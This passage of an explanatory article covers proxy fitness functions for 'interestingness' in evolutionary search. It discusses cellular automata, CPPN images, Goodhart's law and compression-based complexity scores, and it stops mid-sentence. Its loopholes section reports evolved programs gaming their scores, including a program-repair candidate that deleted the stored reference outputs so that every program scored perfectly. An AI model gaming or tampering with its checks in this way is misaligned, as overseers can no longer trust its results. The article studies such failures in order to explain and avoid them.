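# Proxy fitness functions for interestingness in evolutionary search

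## Fitness functions, proxies and interestingness

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods, loosely modelled on biological evolution, that improve a collection of candidate solutions through repeated selection and random variation. Engineers use it to plan work schedules and robot movements, where they can measure success in quantities such as hours lost or energy used. Some researchers use it for a vaguer aim, which is to produce patterns, pictures or mathematical statements that people will find interesting. No instrument measures interestingness, but the search still needs a number to work with, so the researchers supply a proxy. The results depend heavily on how well that proxy tracks what people respond to.

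### The evolutionary loop

A run begins with a population of candidates, usually random ones. The program evaluates each candidate by computing a score for it, then selects the higher scorers as parents. Crossover combines parts of two parents into a child, and mutation makes a small random change to the child. The children replace the old population and the next generation begins.

```
population = N random candidates
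repeat:
    for each candidate c: score[c] = fitness(c)
    parents = the candidates with the highest scores
    population = N children, each made by
                 mutate(crossover(parent_1, parent_2))
```

Many evolutionary search programs carry the best parent over unchanged, so the top score can never fall from one generation to the next. But this tends to make the population cluster early around one fairly good candidate.

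Hill climbing is the same loop with a population of one and no crossover:

```
current = a random candidate
repeat:
    trial = mutate(current)
    if fitness(trial) >= fitness(current): current = trial
```

The name "hill climbing" comes from picturing the candidates as a landscape whose height at each point is the score. A hill climber never steps downhill, so it gets stuck on any peak where every available mutation leads down, even if there is a much higher peak elsewhere. A population can occupy several slopes at once, and crossover can jump between them, which helps but doesn't guarantee reaching the highest peak.

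### Fitness functions and proxies

In both programs, `fitness(c)` stands for the fitness function, which gives each candidate the number the program uses for selection. Formally, it is a map *f* from the set of possible candidates to the real numbers. Only the order of those numbers matters in these two programs, so doubling every score would not change which candidates win. The experimenter controls the search mainly by choosing *f* and deciding what the program may vary.

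An engineer designing a bridge can write *f* down, at least roughly, from the bridge's weight and the load it bears. Interestingness is harder to write down. It is a judgement that a pattern, image or result is worth attention, and it depends partly on the person. The same pattern may interest someone the first time they see it and bore them the tenth. People also tend to recognise interestingness on sight without being able to list in advance the features that would produce it. A programmer can always write some formula and name it "interestingness", but only people can settle whether they agree with its output.

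A person can do the selecting instead, but this is slow. A population of 100 over 500 generations needs 50,000 evaluations, which take about 69 hours at five seconds each. Artists and researchers have nonetheless built such tools. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that most of the early ones served a single user, whose fatigue limited the length of a run.

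The usual alternative is a proxy, a computable score that stands in for a quality no program can compute directly. The value it assigns is the measured score. Compressed length is a typical example. *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems* (2019) applies it to simulations made of a row or grid of cells. If *s* is the state of the cells at time *t*, the score is

*C*(*t*) = length of comp(*s*),

where comp is an ordinary compression program. A blank grid shrinks to almost nothing, because a very short description covers it. A grid full of varied detail needs more bytes. So far the score and human taste agree, since hardly anyone finds a blank grid interesting. But random static scarcely compresses at all, and it therefore gets one of the highest scores available.

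### Cellular automata

A search's substrate is the family of possible simulations or artefacts it explores. Researchers in this field have relied most on two substrates. The older is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each hold one of a few values. All the cells update together in discrete steps, and a single fixed rule sets each cell's next value from the current values in its immediate neighbourhood.

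The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway. Martin Gardner, in *The Game of Life, Part I*, a book chapter that grew out of a 1970 magazine column, sets out the rule on an endless checkerboard where each cell is live or empty and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and any other live cell dies. An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Nothing in the rule mentions movement, yet some patterns travel. The glider has five live cells and returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal:

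```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, takes 1,103 steps to settle and sends out six gliders on the way.

Conway searched for the Game of Life's rule by trial over a long period, using his own judgement instead of a fitness function. He wanted simple starting patterns to change for a considerable time before they died out, froze or fell into a cycle. He also wanted some patterns that seemed to grow for ever, but none for which a simple proof of unlimited growth existed. When Gardner introduced the game in *Scientific American* in October 1970, he wrote that the aim was to make the population's behaviour "unpredictable",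 which became "both interesting and unpredictable" in his later book version.

The standard vocabulary for what cellular automata do comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. In *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (1984), he studied automata made of a single row of cells. He printed each step beneath the one before, so that a whole run became one picture, and sorted the pictures into four classes. The shares in the table are his approximate figures for two-valued cells, under rules that use only the sum of the values in the neighbourhood and leave an empty row empty. "Range 2" means the neighbourhood reaches two cells to either side.

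| Class | What a random starting row turns into | Share of rules, range 2 | Share of rules, range 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same value everywhere | 25% | 9% |
| 2 | Separate simple structures, fixed or repeating | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | A chaotic pattern | 53% | 73% |
| 4 | Complex localised structures, some of them long-lived | 6% | 6% |

Wolfram made this division by eye. In a later account, *Four Classes of Behavior*, he writes that one can "almost always" place a pattern in a class "quite easily". *Classification of Complex Systems Based on Transients* (2020) describes the scheme as informal and argues that an ideal classification would rest on a rigorously defined, easily measured property, in effect a proxy, that could guide researchers towards automata with complex behaviour.

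The demand makes sense because class 4 rules are rare. Packard and Wolfram (1985), in *Two-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, found the same four classes on square grids and put the Game of Life in class 4. They then drew a random sample of several thousand rules of Life's general type, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and the sum of its neighbours'. They found no other definite class 4 rules except a few simple variants of Life. There are about 300,000 rules of that type. Without the restriction to sums, there are about 10<sup>154</sup> rules for two-valued cells with eight neighbours, far too many to inspect one at a time.

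### Images drawn by small networks

The other common substrate is pictures. Evolving a list of pixel values directly works poorly. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) uses images of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour channels and four intensities per channel. That allows 4<sup>12,288</sup> different images, a number with about 7,400 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. Mutating one pixel barely changes the image. Like much earlier work, the paper therefore evolves a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that draws an image by computing a colour for each coordinate.

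*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes the networks behind Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing among them. Each network produces an image by running once for every pixel. Its inputs are the pixel's coordinates, *x* and *y*, and its distance from the centre, *d* = √(*x*² + *y*²). Each node multiplies its inputs by connection weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The network's three outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

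The nodes do not all use the same function, and the mixture gives CPPN images their look. A Gaussian, the bell curve, takes the same value at *x* and −*x*, so it produces mirror symmetry. A sine wave produces repetition. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) adds step-like functions such as the sigmoid, which let a part of the network respond only where several conditions hold together. A toy network for a grey image might compute

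brightness = σ( *a*·e<sup>−*x*²</sup> + *b*·sin(*c*·*y*) ),

where σ is a sigmoid that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With *a* and *b* positive, the first term draws a bright vertical band down the middle and the second lays horizontal stripes across the picture.

Mutation changes the network, which in turn changes the image. Raising the weight *c* narrows all the stripes, and the image stays symmetric because *x* still enters only as *x*². Replacing the sine with a Gaussian reduces the stripes to one horizontal band, and the image becomes a soft cross. Adding a connection from *x* directly to the output breaks the symmetry and makes one side brighter. Mutation can also add nodes. In the usual algorithm, NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), the first networks connect inputs directly to outputs, as *CPPN2GAN* (2020) explains, and structure accumulates over the generations.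 A new node placed after a symmetric one can receive a symmetric pattern as its input, so, as Kumar and colleagues point out, later networks can build on regularities that evolved in earlier ones.

Structural changes are usually rarer than weight changes. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) uses CPPNs to generate starting patterns for Lenia, a cellular automaton with smoothly varying values. Its settings include a 0.02 probability of adding a node and a 0.1 mutation rate for the node functions. In Picbreeder, users could set the strength of mutation. If they picked several parents, the program applied crossover as well as mutation.

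### Goodhart's law

The standard warning about proxies comes from economics. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, wrote that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the warning its familiar wording in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had used nearly the same words the year before. The warning describes a tendency and is not backed by a theorem.

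In Goodhart's setting, people change their behaviour once an authority starts using a number to guide its decisions. Selection in an evolutionary search has a similar effect without intent, because it keeps whatever scores high, including candidates that score high for reasons unrelated to the aim. The resulting gap between the score and the aim depends on the errors in the score and on how strongly the search selects.

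In the Game of Life, the number of steps before a pattern settles is a decent proxy for interestingness among a handful of small patterns under one carefully chosen rule. Of the five shapes that four edge-joined cells can form, Gardner calls the T-shaped one "the most interesting of the lot". It takes nine steps to turn into a group of four oscillators, while the other four shapes settle within three. Among the five-cell shapes, the proxy would pick out the R pentomino, which is also the one that enthusiasts around the world followed until it settled. The proxy fails when a search can vary the rule as well as the starting pattern. The search would then favour chaotic patterns, because class 3 rules are plentiful and a large grid can run under them for an astronomically long time before it has to repeat itself.

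The example involves an aim (a little world worth watching), a score (the number of steps before it settles) and a result (the rule and pattern that the search returns). People who write about these experiments easily confuse the three, which makes it harder to work out why a result is dull. If a dull result has a low score, the search has probably got stuck, and a better search may help. If its score is high, the proxy is at fault, and searching harder will probably produce more dull results.

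CPPN images tend to be smooth and are often symmetrical even before selection, so an attractive picture at the end of a run may result more from the CPPN encoding than from the fitness score. One way to check is to compare it with pictures from a run that selects at random.

### How researchers observe interestingness

Gardner singled out the T-shaped pattern from a group of five in his remark. This is the most basic kind of evidence that a pattern is interesting, and experiments collect it more systematically.

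Researchers sometimes label automata, for example by sorting them into Wolfram's classes. Labels are quick to use, but they record only distinctions chosen in advance. "Class 4" also describes a pattern's behaviour rather than how interesting it is, and a viewer may well prefer a class 3 pattern full of regular triangular clearings to a sparse class 4 one.

People can choose between images without sorting them into categories. A Picbreeder user saw a screen of candidate images and picked one or more as parents for the next generation. Users later published the images they wanted to keep, and the surviving data cover 9,758 published images with their ancestries, from 2008 to around 2016. However, each choice depends on what else is on the screen, so a user shown fifteen dull images still picks the best of them. A user may also pick an image for what it might turn into.

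Ratings put every item on one scale, commonly whole numbers from 1 to 5, so researchers can compare images that never appeared side by side. However, one person's 3 may be another's 4. In the replication by Earle and colleagues, vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together, made both the choices and the ratings. The results therefore measure the models' preferences. Finding out whether people share them takes a separate test.

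People may also disagree, and their answers can depend on how the question is worded. Someone may call an image interesting without finding it beautiful or wanting to hang it on a wall. A study that reports agreement with "human judgement" has to specify who judged and what they were asked.

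## Why selection pulls a score away from its target

Let *G* be a candidate's true quality, expressed as a number such as the average rating that a particular group of people would give it, and let *M* be its measured score. Statisticians call the difference, ξ = *M* − *G*, noise. A fixed formula such as compressed length gives a candidate the same score every time, so repeating the measurement cannot average the noise away, and a mutated copy tends to inherit much of its parent's noise along with its parent's quality.

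### How the winner's score overstates its quality

In a case favorable to the proxy, *G* and ξ are independent across the candidates, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is then too high as often as it is too low, and its correlation with quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Suppose we know a candidate's score and nothing else about it. Since *G* and ξ have the same distribution, their expected values given *M* must be equal. They also have to add up to *M*. So

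E[*G* | *M*] = *M*/2.

The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 10 scores averages about 2.2, and the candidate behind it is worth about 1.1. The same arithmetic works for larger pools:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Best true quality in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
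| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the pool grows, the winner gets better, but the amount by which its score overestimates its quality also rises, from 1.1 to 3.4. In every row, the winner has about 71% of the quality that selection on *G* itself would have delivered, which matches the correlation. Searching harder is still worthwhile here, but the winning score is not a reliable estimate of the winner's quality.

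The correlation weakens to only about 0.25 among the top thousandth of scorers, because their scores are close together while their true quality still varies widely. If people rank the 20 highest-scoring images and their ranking barely matches the program's, the researcher has therefore learned little about the proxy. A fairer test also includes low-scoring images.

### Noise with a heavy tail

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of selection depends heavily on the tail of the noise, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. Under a normal distribution, it falls so quickly that very large errors are extremely rare.

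Suppose true quality *G* runs from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and selection keeps only candidates whose score is above some threshold. Each entry in the table is how many times more likely the best possible candidate (*G* = 1) is to pass than the worst (*G* = 0).

| Noise | Bar at 2 | Bar at 4 | Bar at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 7 | 43 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
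| Power law, density falling as *x*<sup>−3.5</sup> from *x* = 1 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

With normal noise, raising the threshold separates good candidates from bad ones more and more sharply. With exponential noise, raising it makes no further difference. With power-law noise, the advantage of good candidates shrinks towards zero, because only candidates with enormous errors clear a very high threshold, and bad candidates are nearly as likely to have such errors as good ones. Candidates picked at random have an average quality of 0.5. Those that clear a threshold of 10 average about 0.9 under normal noise, 0.58 under exponential noise and 0.52 under power-law noise. The power-law average peaks at about 0.64, with the threshold near 2.

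El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection on the score stops improving the goal, and strong when it makes the goal worse. In their example of the weak form, the goal has a maximum and the noise is exponential, so the correlation between score and goal is exactly zero among candidates that score above a certain threshold. The strong form appears when the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, which makes the correlation negative among the top scorers.

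Among selected candidates, the correlation between score and quality can turn negative even though the noise is independent of quality. Under the power law in the table, the errors above any threshold average 5/3 of that threshold. If the cutoff is a score of 10, a candidate of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, so the passing candidates of that quality have an average error of 15 and an average score of 16. A candidate of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10, so those that pass have a higher average score, 16.7.

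If quality instead has the thicker tail, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1. This would help a search in a domain where a few masterpieces are vastly better than everything else, provided the proxy reflects the difference. It can't help much when *G* is a rating from 1 to 5. A cellular automaton's settling time is plausibly heavy-tailed, since chaotic rules can run vastly longer than the rest. Taking the logarithm would compress the extreme values but preserve the order of the scores, so the search would select the same candidates.

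For heavy-tailed noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on safe selection: the fraction of candidates kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least about the top half, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and an evolutionary run that makes 50,000 evaluations and returns one winner is far more selective than that. The limit is not universal, however. In one of their cases where goal and noise both follow power laws, the harm begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

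They also simulated a toy model of a recommendation program with one adjustable setting. The score underestimated how far the program's suggestions would shift a user's tastes. Across 100,000 random settings, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, which would look reassuring in most validation studies. Yet the highest-scoring setting was worth 986 on the true goal, while the best setting was worth 56,539.

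All the theorems above assume that the noise is independent of quality. This is doubtful for interestingness, because the features that mislead a formula may also be the ones that bore people. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. They found that when quality and noise are both normally distributed and quality varies more, quality still rises without limit as the correlation fades, an outcome they call benign. But in a case they built where low-quality candidates tend to have the largest errors, the expected quality of the top scorers falls to zero, and it falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail. Light-tailed noise therefore doesn't guarantee safety if the errors are concentrated on bad candidates.

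### A score that is right only up to a point

So far this section has treated the search as one large draw from a fixed pool. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in a footnote to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that an evolutionary search breeds each generation from the winners of the last. This changes which candidates are likely to appear. After a few hundred generations, the population may consist of candidates that random sampling would practically never produce, and nobody has checked whether the proxy works on them.

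A second example has no noise. Each candidate has a single trait *c* between 0 and 1, its quality is *G* = 4*c*(1 − *c*), and the search maximises *c*.

| *c* (the score) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *G* (the quality) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0 |

A hill climber that starts at *c* = 0.1 accepts every mutation that raises *c*. These mutations improve the candidate until *c* reaches 0.5, then make it worse. The run ends at *c* = 1, with the highest possible score and a quality of zero. Compressed length behaves much like this on cellular automata, where the most interesting patterns tend to lie between blank grids and static.

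Testing the proxy beforehand may not reveal the problem. The correlation between score and quality is 0.97 if the test candidates' values of *c* are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, but −0.97 if they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Random starting candidates could easily all come from the lower half, since simple random networks tend to draw simple pictures. A researcher who validated the score on them would see a strong correlation and no sign that it reverses at higher values of *c*.

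Unlike in the first example, even modest selection can lower average quality here. If *c* is spread evenly over the whole range, a candidate picked at random has an average quality of 0.67, while the highest-scoring of 10 averages 0.30. With independent normal noise, the highest-scoring of 10 always has a higher average quality than a random pick.

### Stopping early

The remedy in the second example is to stop at *c* = 0.5, but the score doesn't show when to stop, because it rises past 0.5 just as it rose past 0.4. Stopping early would reduce quality if the noise were normal, but if it were exponential, stopping early would save computing time without reducing quality.

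We can't tell which of these situations applies without knowing how the errors are distributed, and we can't know that without *G*. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes this argument about general-purpose AI systems. Nobody can write the true goal down mathematically, so nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and the paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. A limit chosen without knowing the turning point may fall before or after it.

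Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) considers a less demanding strategy called "chill optimization", which means optimising the proxy until things get worse, then stopping and trying to build a better one. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. Neth doubts that people can usually tell, because the true value may depend on things they can't measure and the damage may arrive late.

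Both worries are smaller for evolved pictures than for public policy, because anyone can look at a picture and see immediately whether it is dull. If a program saves the best image of every tenth generation, a run of 500 generations produces 50 images. At five seconds each, a person can view them all in about four minutes and choose from any stage of the run, so they do not have to stop it at the right moment. This works only if the run passed through the good region in small enough steps to produce a saved image there.

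Stopping at the first decline can also be premature. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed a case with log-normal noise, another skewed distribution, in which expected quality rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before. They could not prove the result and caution that it may not hold with less noise.

### Loopholes in digital evolution

In practice, a search often finds the errors in a score easily. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose programs surprised them. In one, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction in 1994. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and the fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures instead evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over,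 and some added a somersault to travel further.

A rigid tower 20 metres high that topples about its base moves its centre 10 metres sideways, which averages one metre per second over the ten seconds. A taller tower scores higher. Growing taller takes only a few mutations, while walking needs limbs and a controller that work together. Sims stopped towers from scoring this way by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

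The other case comes from automatic program repair, in which evolution edits faulty software. The fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, though they were visibly broken. One of them had deleted those files when it ran, and with nothing to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. The score no longer distinguished between candidates, so selection could not favor the better ones.

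Fixing one loophole in a fitness function may open another. Peter Krcah, who also worked with block creatures, wanted them to jump and first scored how high the centre of gravity got. Some creatures evolved into motionless towers. He then scored how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, and some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. They were long poles with a heavy head, and they kicked off and tipped over so that the foot swung into the air.

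These stories come from a "greatest hits" selection of 32 out of about 90 submissions, so we can't use them to estimate how often searches go wrong. But Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common source of surprise in the field. With most of the loopholes, a person who looked at the result could see at once that it was wrong. An exception is Marc Schoenauer's attempt to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. The layouts scored very well and delighted the experimenters, until an expert in seismic data dismissed them as impossible. Interestingness has no equivalent expert, and a researcher who has watched a score climb may be inclined to find the highest-scoring result interesting.

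### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four variants according to what breaks the link between the score and the goal.

The first variant, regressional, is the overestimate in the *M*/2 calculation. It arises with every inexact score, because selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to handle, because anyone who knows the distributions can correct the estimate. In the normal example, the correction halves every score, which removes the overestimate but leaves the ranking, and therefore the search, unchanged. The correction would change the ranking only if some types of candidate had noisier scores than others.

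Extremal Goodhart effects occur when selection moves the candidates into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. That relationship may have been a simplification that fitted the familiar range, or a different process may take over beyond some boundary, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge to measure correctly. The 4*c*(1 − *c*) example and Sims's towers are both cases of this effect. Speed over ten seconds is a fair sign of locomotion among low, wriggling bodies, but it mostly reflects height among very tall ones.

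In the causal variant, someone acts on the score, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks the score's link to the target. A teacher who alters the marks on a test does not make the pupils know more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a milder example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned score may favour length, and selecting on it then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this will probably look much like the regressional variant in experimental data.

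The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals who responds to the choice of score. Manheim and Garrabrant include the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

The regressional and extremal variants need only selection, so they can affect any evolutionary search. Causal effects need changes that raise the score without improving quality, which mutation can produce by accident. A search that selected pictures for the number of edges, because pictures of recognisable objects have many, could add edges without ever producing an object. The file-deleting program changed the measuring apparatus itself, which is possible only when candidates can act on the computer that scores them. An image-drawing network that returns three colour values per pixel cannot do this.

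Strictly speaking, the adversarial variant doesn't apply to these candidates, because a cellular automaton rule has no goals and does not know that a score exists. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, notes that this variant is defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal variants are defined statistically. Its author had tentatively considered this mismatch a drawback but has more or less come to accept it. One event can therefore belong to two categories. For someone debugging a search, the statistical or causal description is the useful one, because it points to something in the fitness function they can change.

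Some proxies are poor measures even before selection. A commenter on another forum post, *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms*, argued that many of the digital-evolution stories involve ill-advised proxies, which are wrong even for typical candidates, rather than proxies that selection spoils. One can check by comparing score and quality in a random sample before any selection. If score and quality are unrelated in that sample, Goodhart's law does not explain the proxy's failure.

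### Proxy failure

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) proposes a single account of such cases across economics, biology and computing. It opens with Hanoi in 1902, where the colonial government, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails. Residents delivered tails by the thousand, but people began to notice live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the income.

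In this account, a regulator has a goal but rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The agents need not be conscious or even active. In an evolutionary search, they are the candidates, and the selection program acts as the regulator on the researcher's behalf. John and colleagues argue that pressure on the proxy arises under two conditions: selection or reward must depend on it, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that are at least partly independent of the goal. This requires no intent, since random mutation will sooner or later produce candidates that raise the score in these ways.

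They call the result proxy failure, though the divergence is often only partial. Two things may limit it. A proxy with a direct causal link to the goal is hard to raise by other means, and a regulator that itself faces selection can't drift too far. Some proxies also remain informative while their values inflate, as the winner's score did in the normal example. Evolutionary searches usually lack selection on the regulator during a run, because the fitness function stays fixed even if the results become dull. Researchers apply that selection between runs, when they abandon scores that gave them nothing worth publishing. The claim that greater complexity makes failure more likely is still a hypothesis and, as John and colleagues acknowledge, has not been rigorously tested.

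In a commentary, Fernández-Dols (2024) objects to describing proxies as failing or succeeding at all, arguing that an abstract goal has several meanings and no single measure could translate it, so a proxy "succeeds" only as long as a social system is willing to believe in it. The objection is somewhat persuasive for interestingness, because people use the word for quite different reactions. It is much weaker when *G* is something definite, such as the answers of named judges to a fixed question, although a proxy that matches those answers may not match anyone else's.

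Neth adopts the term proxy failure but disputes a standard explanation of why it happens, which comes from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the world has several desirable features, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximising the proxy then drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible value, because if any were higher, one could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a counted feature.

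Whether this is bad depends on a further assumption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition called compactness, which roughly means that one cannot keep moving in any direction without either exceeding the budget or falling below any given level of true value. Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can't explain why maximising a proxy sometimes lowers true value and sometimes raises it. Suppose there are two features, *x* and *y*, neither of which can be negative, and the budget is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. True value is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. Maximising the proxy leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. This lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (2, 2), and compactness holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it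 excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, such as one on which a picture can only be so dull, although proxies can plainly fail on those measures too.

Neth replaces it with two conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", the best attainable states all keep some feature the proxy doesn't count above its minimum, so maximising the proxy doesn't reach any of them. Under "Actual Balance", the starting point has enough of some uncounted feature that losing it entirely would leave things worse than they were, so maximising the proxy produces a state worse than the starting point.

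The distinction suits evolutionary art well. A search usually starts from random candidates, most of which are dull, so there is little to lose and Actual Balance will often fail. Minimal Balance is much easier to satisfy. A run may therefore end with something better than its first generation but still far short of what the substrate could offer, and it will look successful if only the start and end are compared. Neth's results concern where optimisation ends up, not how soon the trouble starts.

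### Deception

A search can also fall short when its score has no error. Suppose that *M* equals *G* exactly, and that quality starts at 0 when *c* = 0, rises to 0.4 at *c* = 0.3, falls to 0.1 at *c* = 0.6 and then rises to 1 at *c* = 1. A hill climber that starts near zero and takes small steps will stop at *c* = 0.3, because it never accepts a lower score. Researchers call such a score deceptive, because climbing it leads away from the intermediate steps that the goal requires. This seems to have happened when researchers tried to re-evolve published Picbreeder images by selecting for resemblance to them.

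Deception leaves the search with a poor result and a low score, whereas a Goodhart failure leaves it with a poor result and a high score. Both can occur in the same run if the score peaks in the wrong place and dips on the way there. A larger population or bigger mutations may overcome deception by carrying a search across the dip at *c* = 0.6, but in the 4*c*(1 − *c*) example they would bring it to the worthless end of the range sooner.

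## Complexity scores for cellular automata

A search that maximizes compressed length ends up at chaotic automata, because random noise compresses worst. In *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, Hugo Cisneros, Josef Sivic and Tomas Mikolov started from this score and modified it step by step to find one that would pick out automata in which structures form and last. They first tested their scores on the 256 elementary cellular automata, each a single row of two-valued cells. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two immediate neighbours, so there are eight possible neighbourhoods and 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules, few enough for a person to inspect every one.

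### Compressed length

They started each automaton from one live cell, ran it for 512 steps and compressed the final row with zlib. Zlib replaces repeated stretches of text with pointers to earlier copies, then gives the most common symbols the shortest codes. The compressed lengths fell into clusters that matched Wolfram's classes. Class 1 and 2 rules had the shortest compressed rows and class 3 rules the longest, with class 4 in between. The six highest-scoring rules were all class 3. Hector Zenil had reported a similar grouping in 2010.

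The interesting rules therefore have intermediate scores, but selecting for an intermediate score wouldn't reliably find them. A row crossed by gliders may compress to about half the length of a row full of noise, but so does a row that is half noise and half blank, which a chaotic rule produces before its pattern has spread across the whole row.

Strictly speaking, zlib's figure for the chaotic rows is far too high. Each row can be fully described by eight bits for the rule, the position of one live cell and the number 512, and a perfect compressor would reduce it to that short description. zlib finds only literal repeats. But a person looking at a chaotic row doesn't see the rule either, which may be why the score matches visual impressions as well as it does.

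### Joint compression

Compression can score a still image too, but an automaton also offers a second state to compare with the first. The next score uses two states, *S*<sub>*t*−τ</sub> and *S*<sub>*t*</sub>, that lie τ steps apart:

μ = [ *C*(*S*<sub>*t*−τ</sub>) + *C*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>) ] / *C*(*S*<sub>*t*−τ</sub> and *S*<sub>*t*</sub> joined end to end).

The numerator is the total size of the two states when compressed separately, and the denominator is their size when compressed as one string. If the states have nothing in common, the two sizes are about equal and μ is close to 1. If the later state repeats the earlier one, the compressor can replace nearly all of it with pointers, and μ approaches 2. A glider on a blank background gives a value in between. It appears in both states at different places, but the compressor has to encode it in full only once. Larger persistent structures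 save more space.

However, the highest-scoring of the 256 rules on random starting rows did nothing interesting. They either copied each row unchanged or shifted it sideways. A pointer can refer back any distance within its range, so a shifted copy takes no more space to encode than an exact one.

The researchers then added a condition: the compressed length had to grow by some minimum amount between the first state and the last. Rules that copy or shift the state leave this length unchanged, so they fail. The rules that passed and also had high joint scores produced complicated but orderly patterns. However, someone still has to choose the cut-off, and the condition doesn't fix a weakness on two-dimensional grids, which zlib reads as one long string, row after row. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, a cell and the one below it are 256 characters apart, and a cell and its own later value are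 65,536 apart. Pointers in zlib reach back only 32,768 characters, so they can't match a structure with what was in the same place in the previous state. zlib also doesn't recognise a rotated or flipped copy of a shape.

### Predicting a cell from its neighbours

The remaining scores replace compression with prediction. The two are closely related, since a program that guesses the next symbol well needs few bits to record where it guessed wrong. Here the task is to guess each cell's value from the cells around it at the same moment, and the loss is

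*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub> | *n*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *N* is the number of cells, *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the actual value of cell *i*, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the arrangement of its neighbours, and *p* is the probability the predictor gave to the actual value. The loss is zero if the neighbours settle every cell with certainty. In static with three possible values, the best anyone can do is to give each value a probability of 1/3, and the loss is log 3, or about 1.10.

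The simplest predictor is a lookup table that records, for every arrangement of neighbours, how often each value appeared in the centre cell. Ranking the elementary rules by the table's loss gave much the same order as ranking them by compressed length, again with chaotic rules at the top. However, larger neighbourhoods require more data than the grid provides. With three values per cell, the eight nearest neighbours have 6,561 possible arrangements, but 24 neighbours have about 282 billion, and the grid has only 65,536 cells.

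A small neural network copes better because it can treat similar arrangements alike. The network has one hidden layer of 10 units. It trains on the state at time *T*, and the researchers measure its loss on that state and then, without further training, on the state τ steps later. The final score is the ratio of the two losses:

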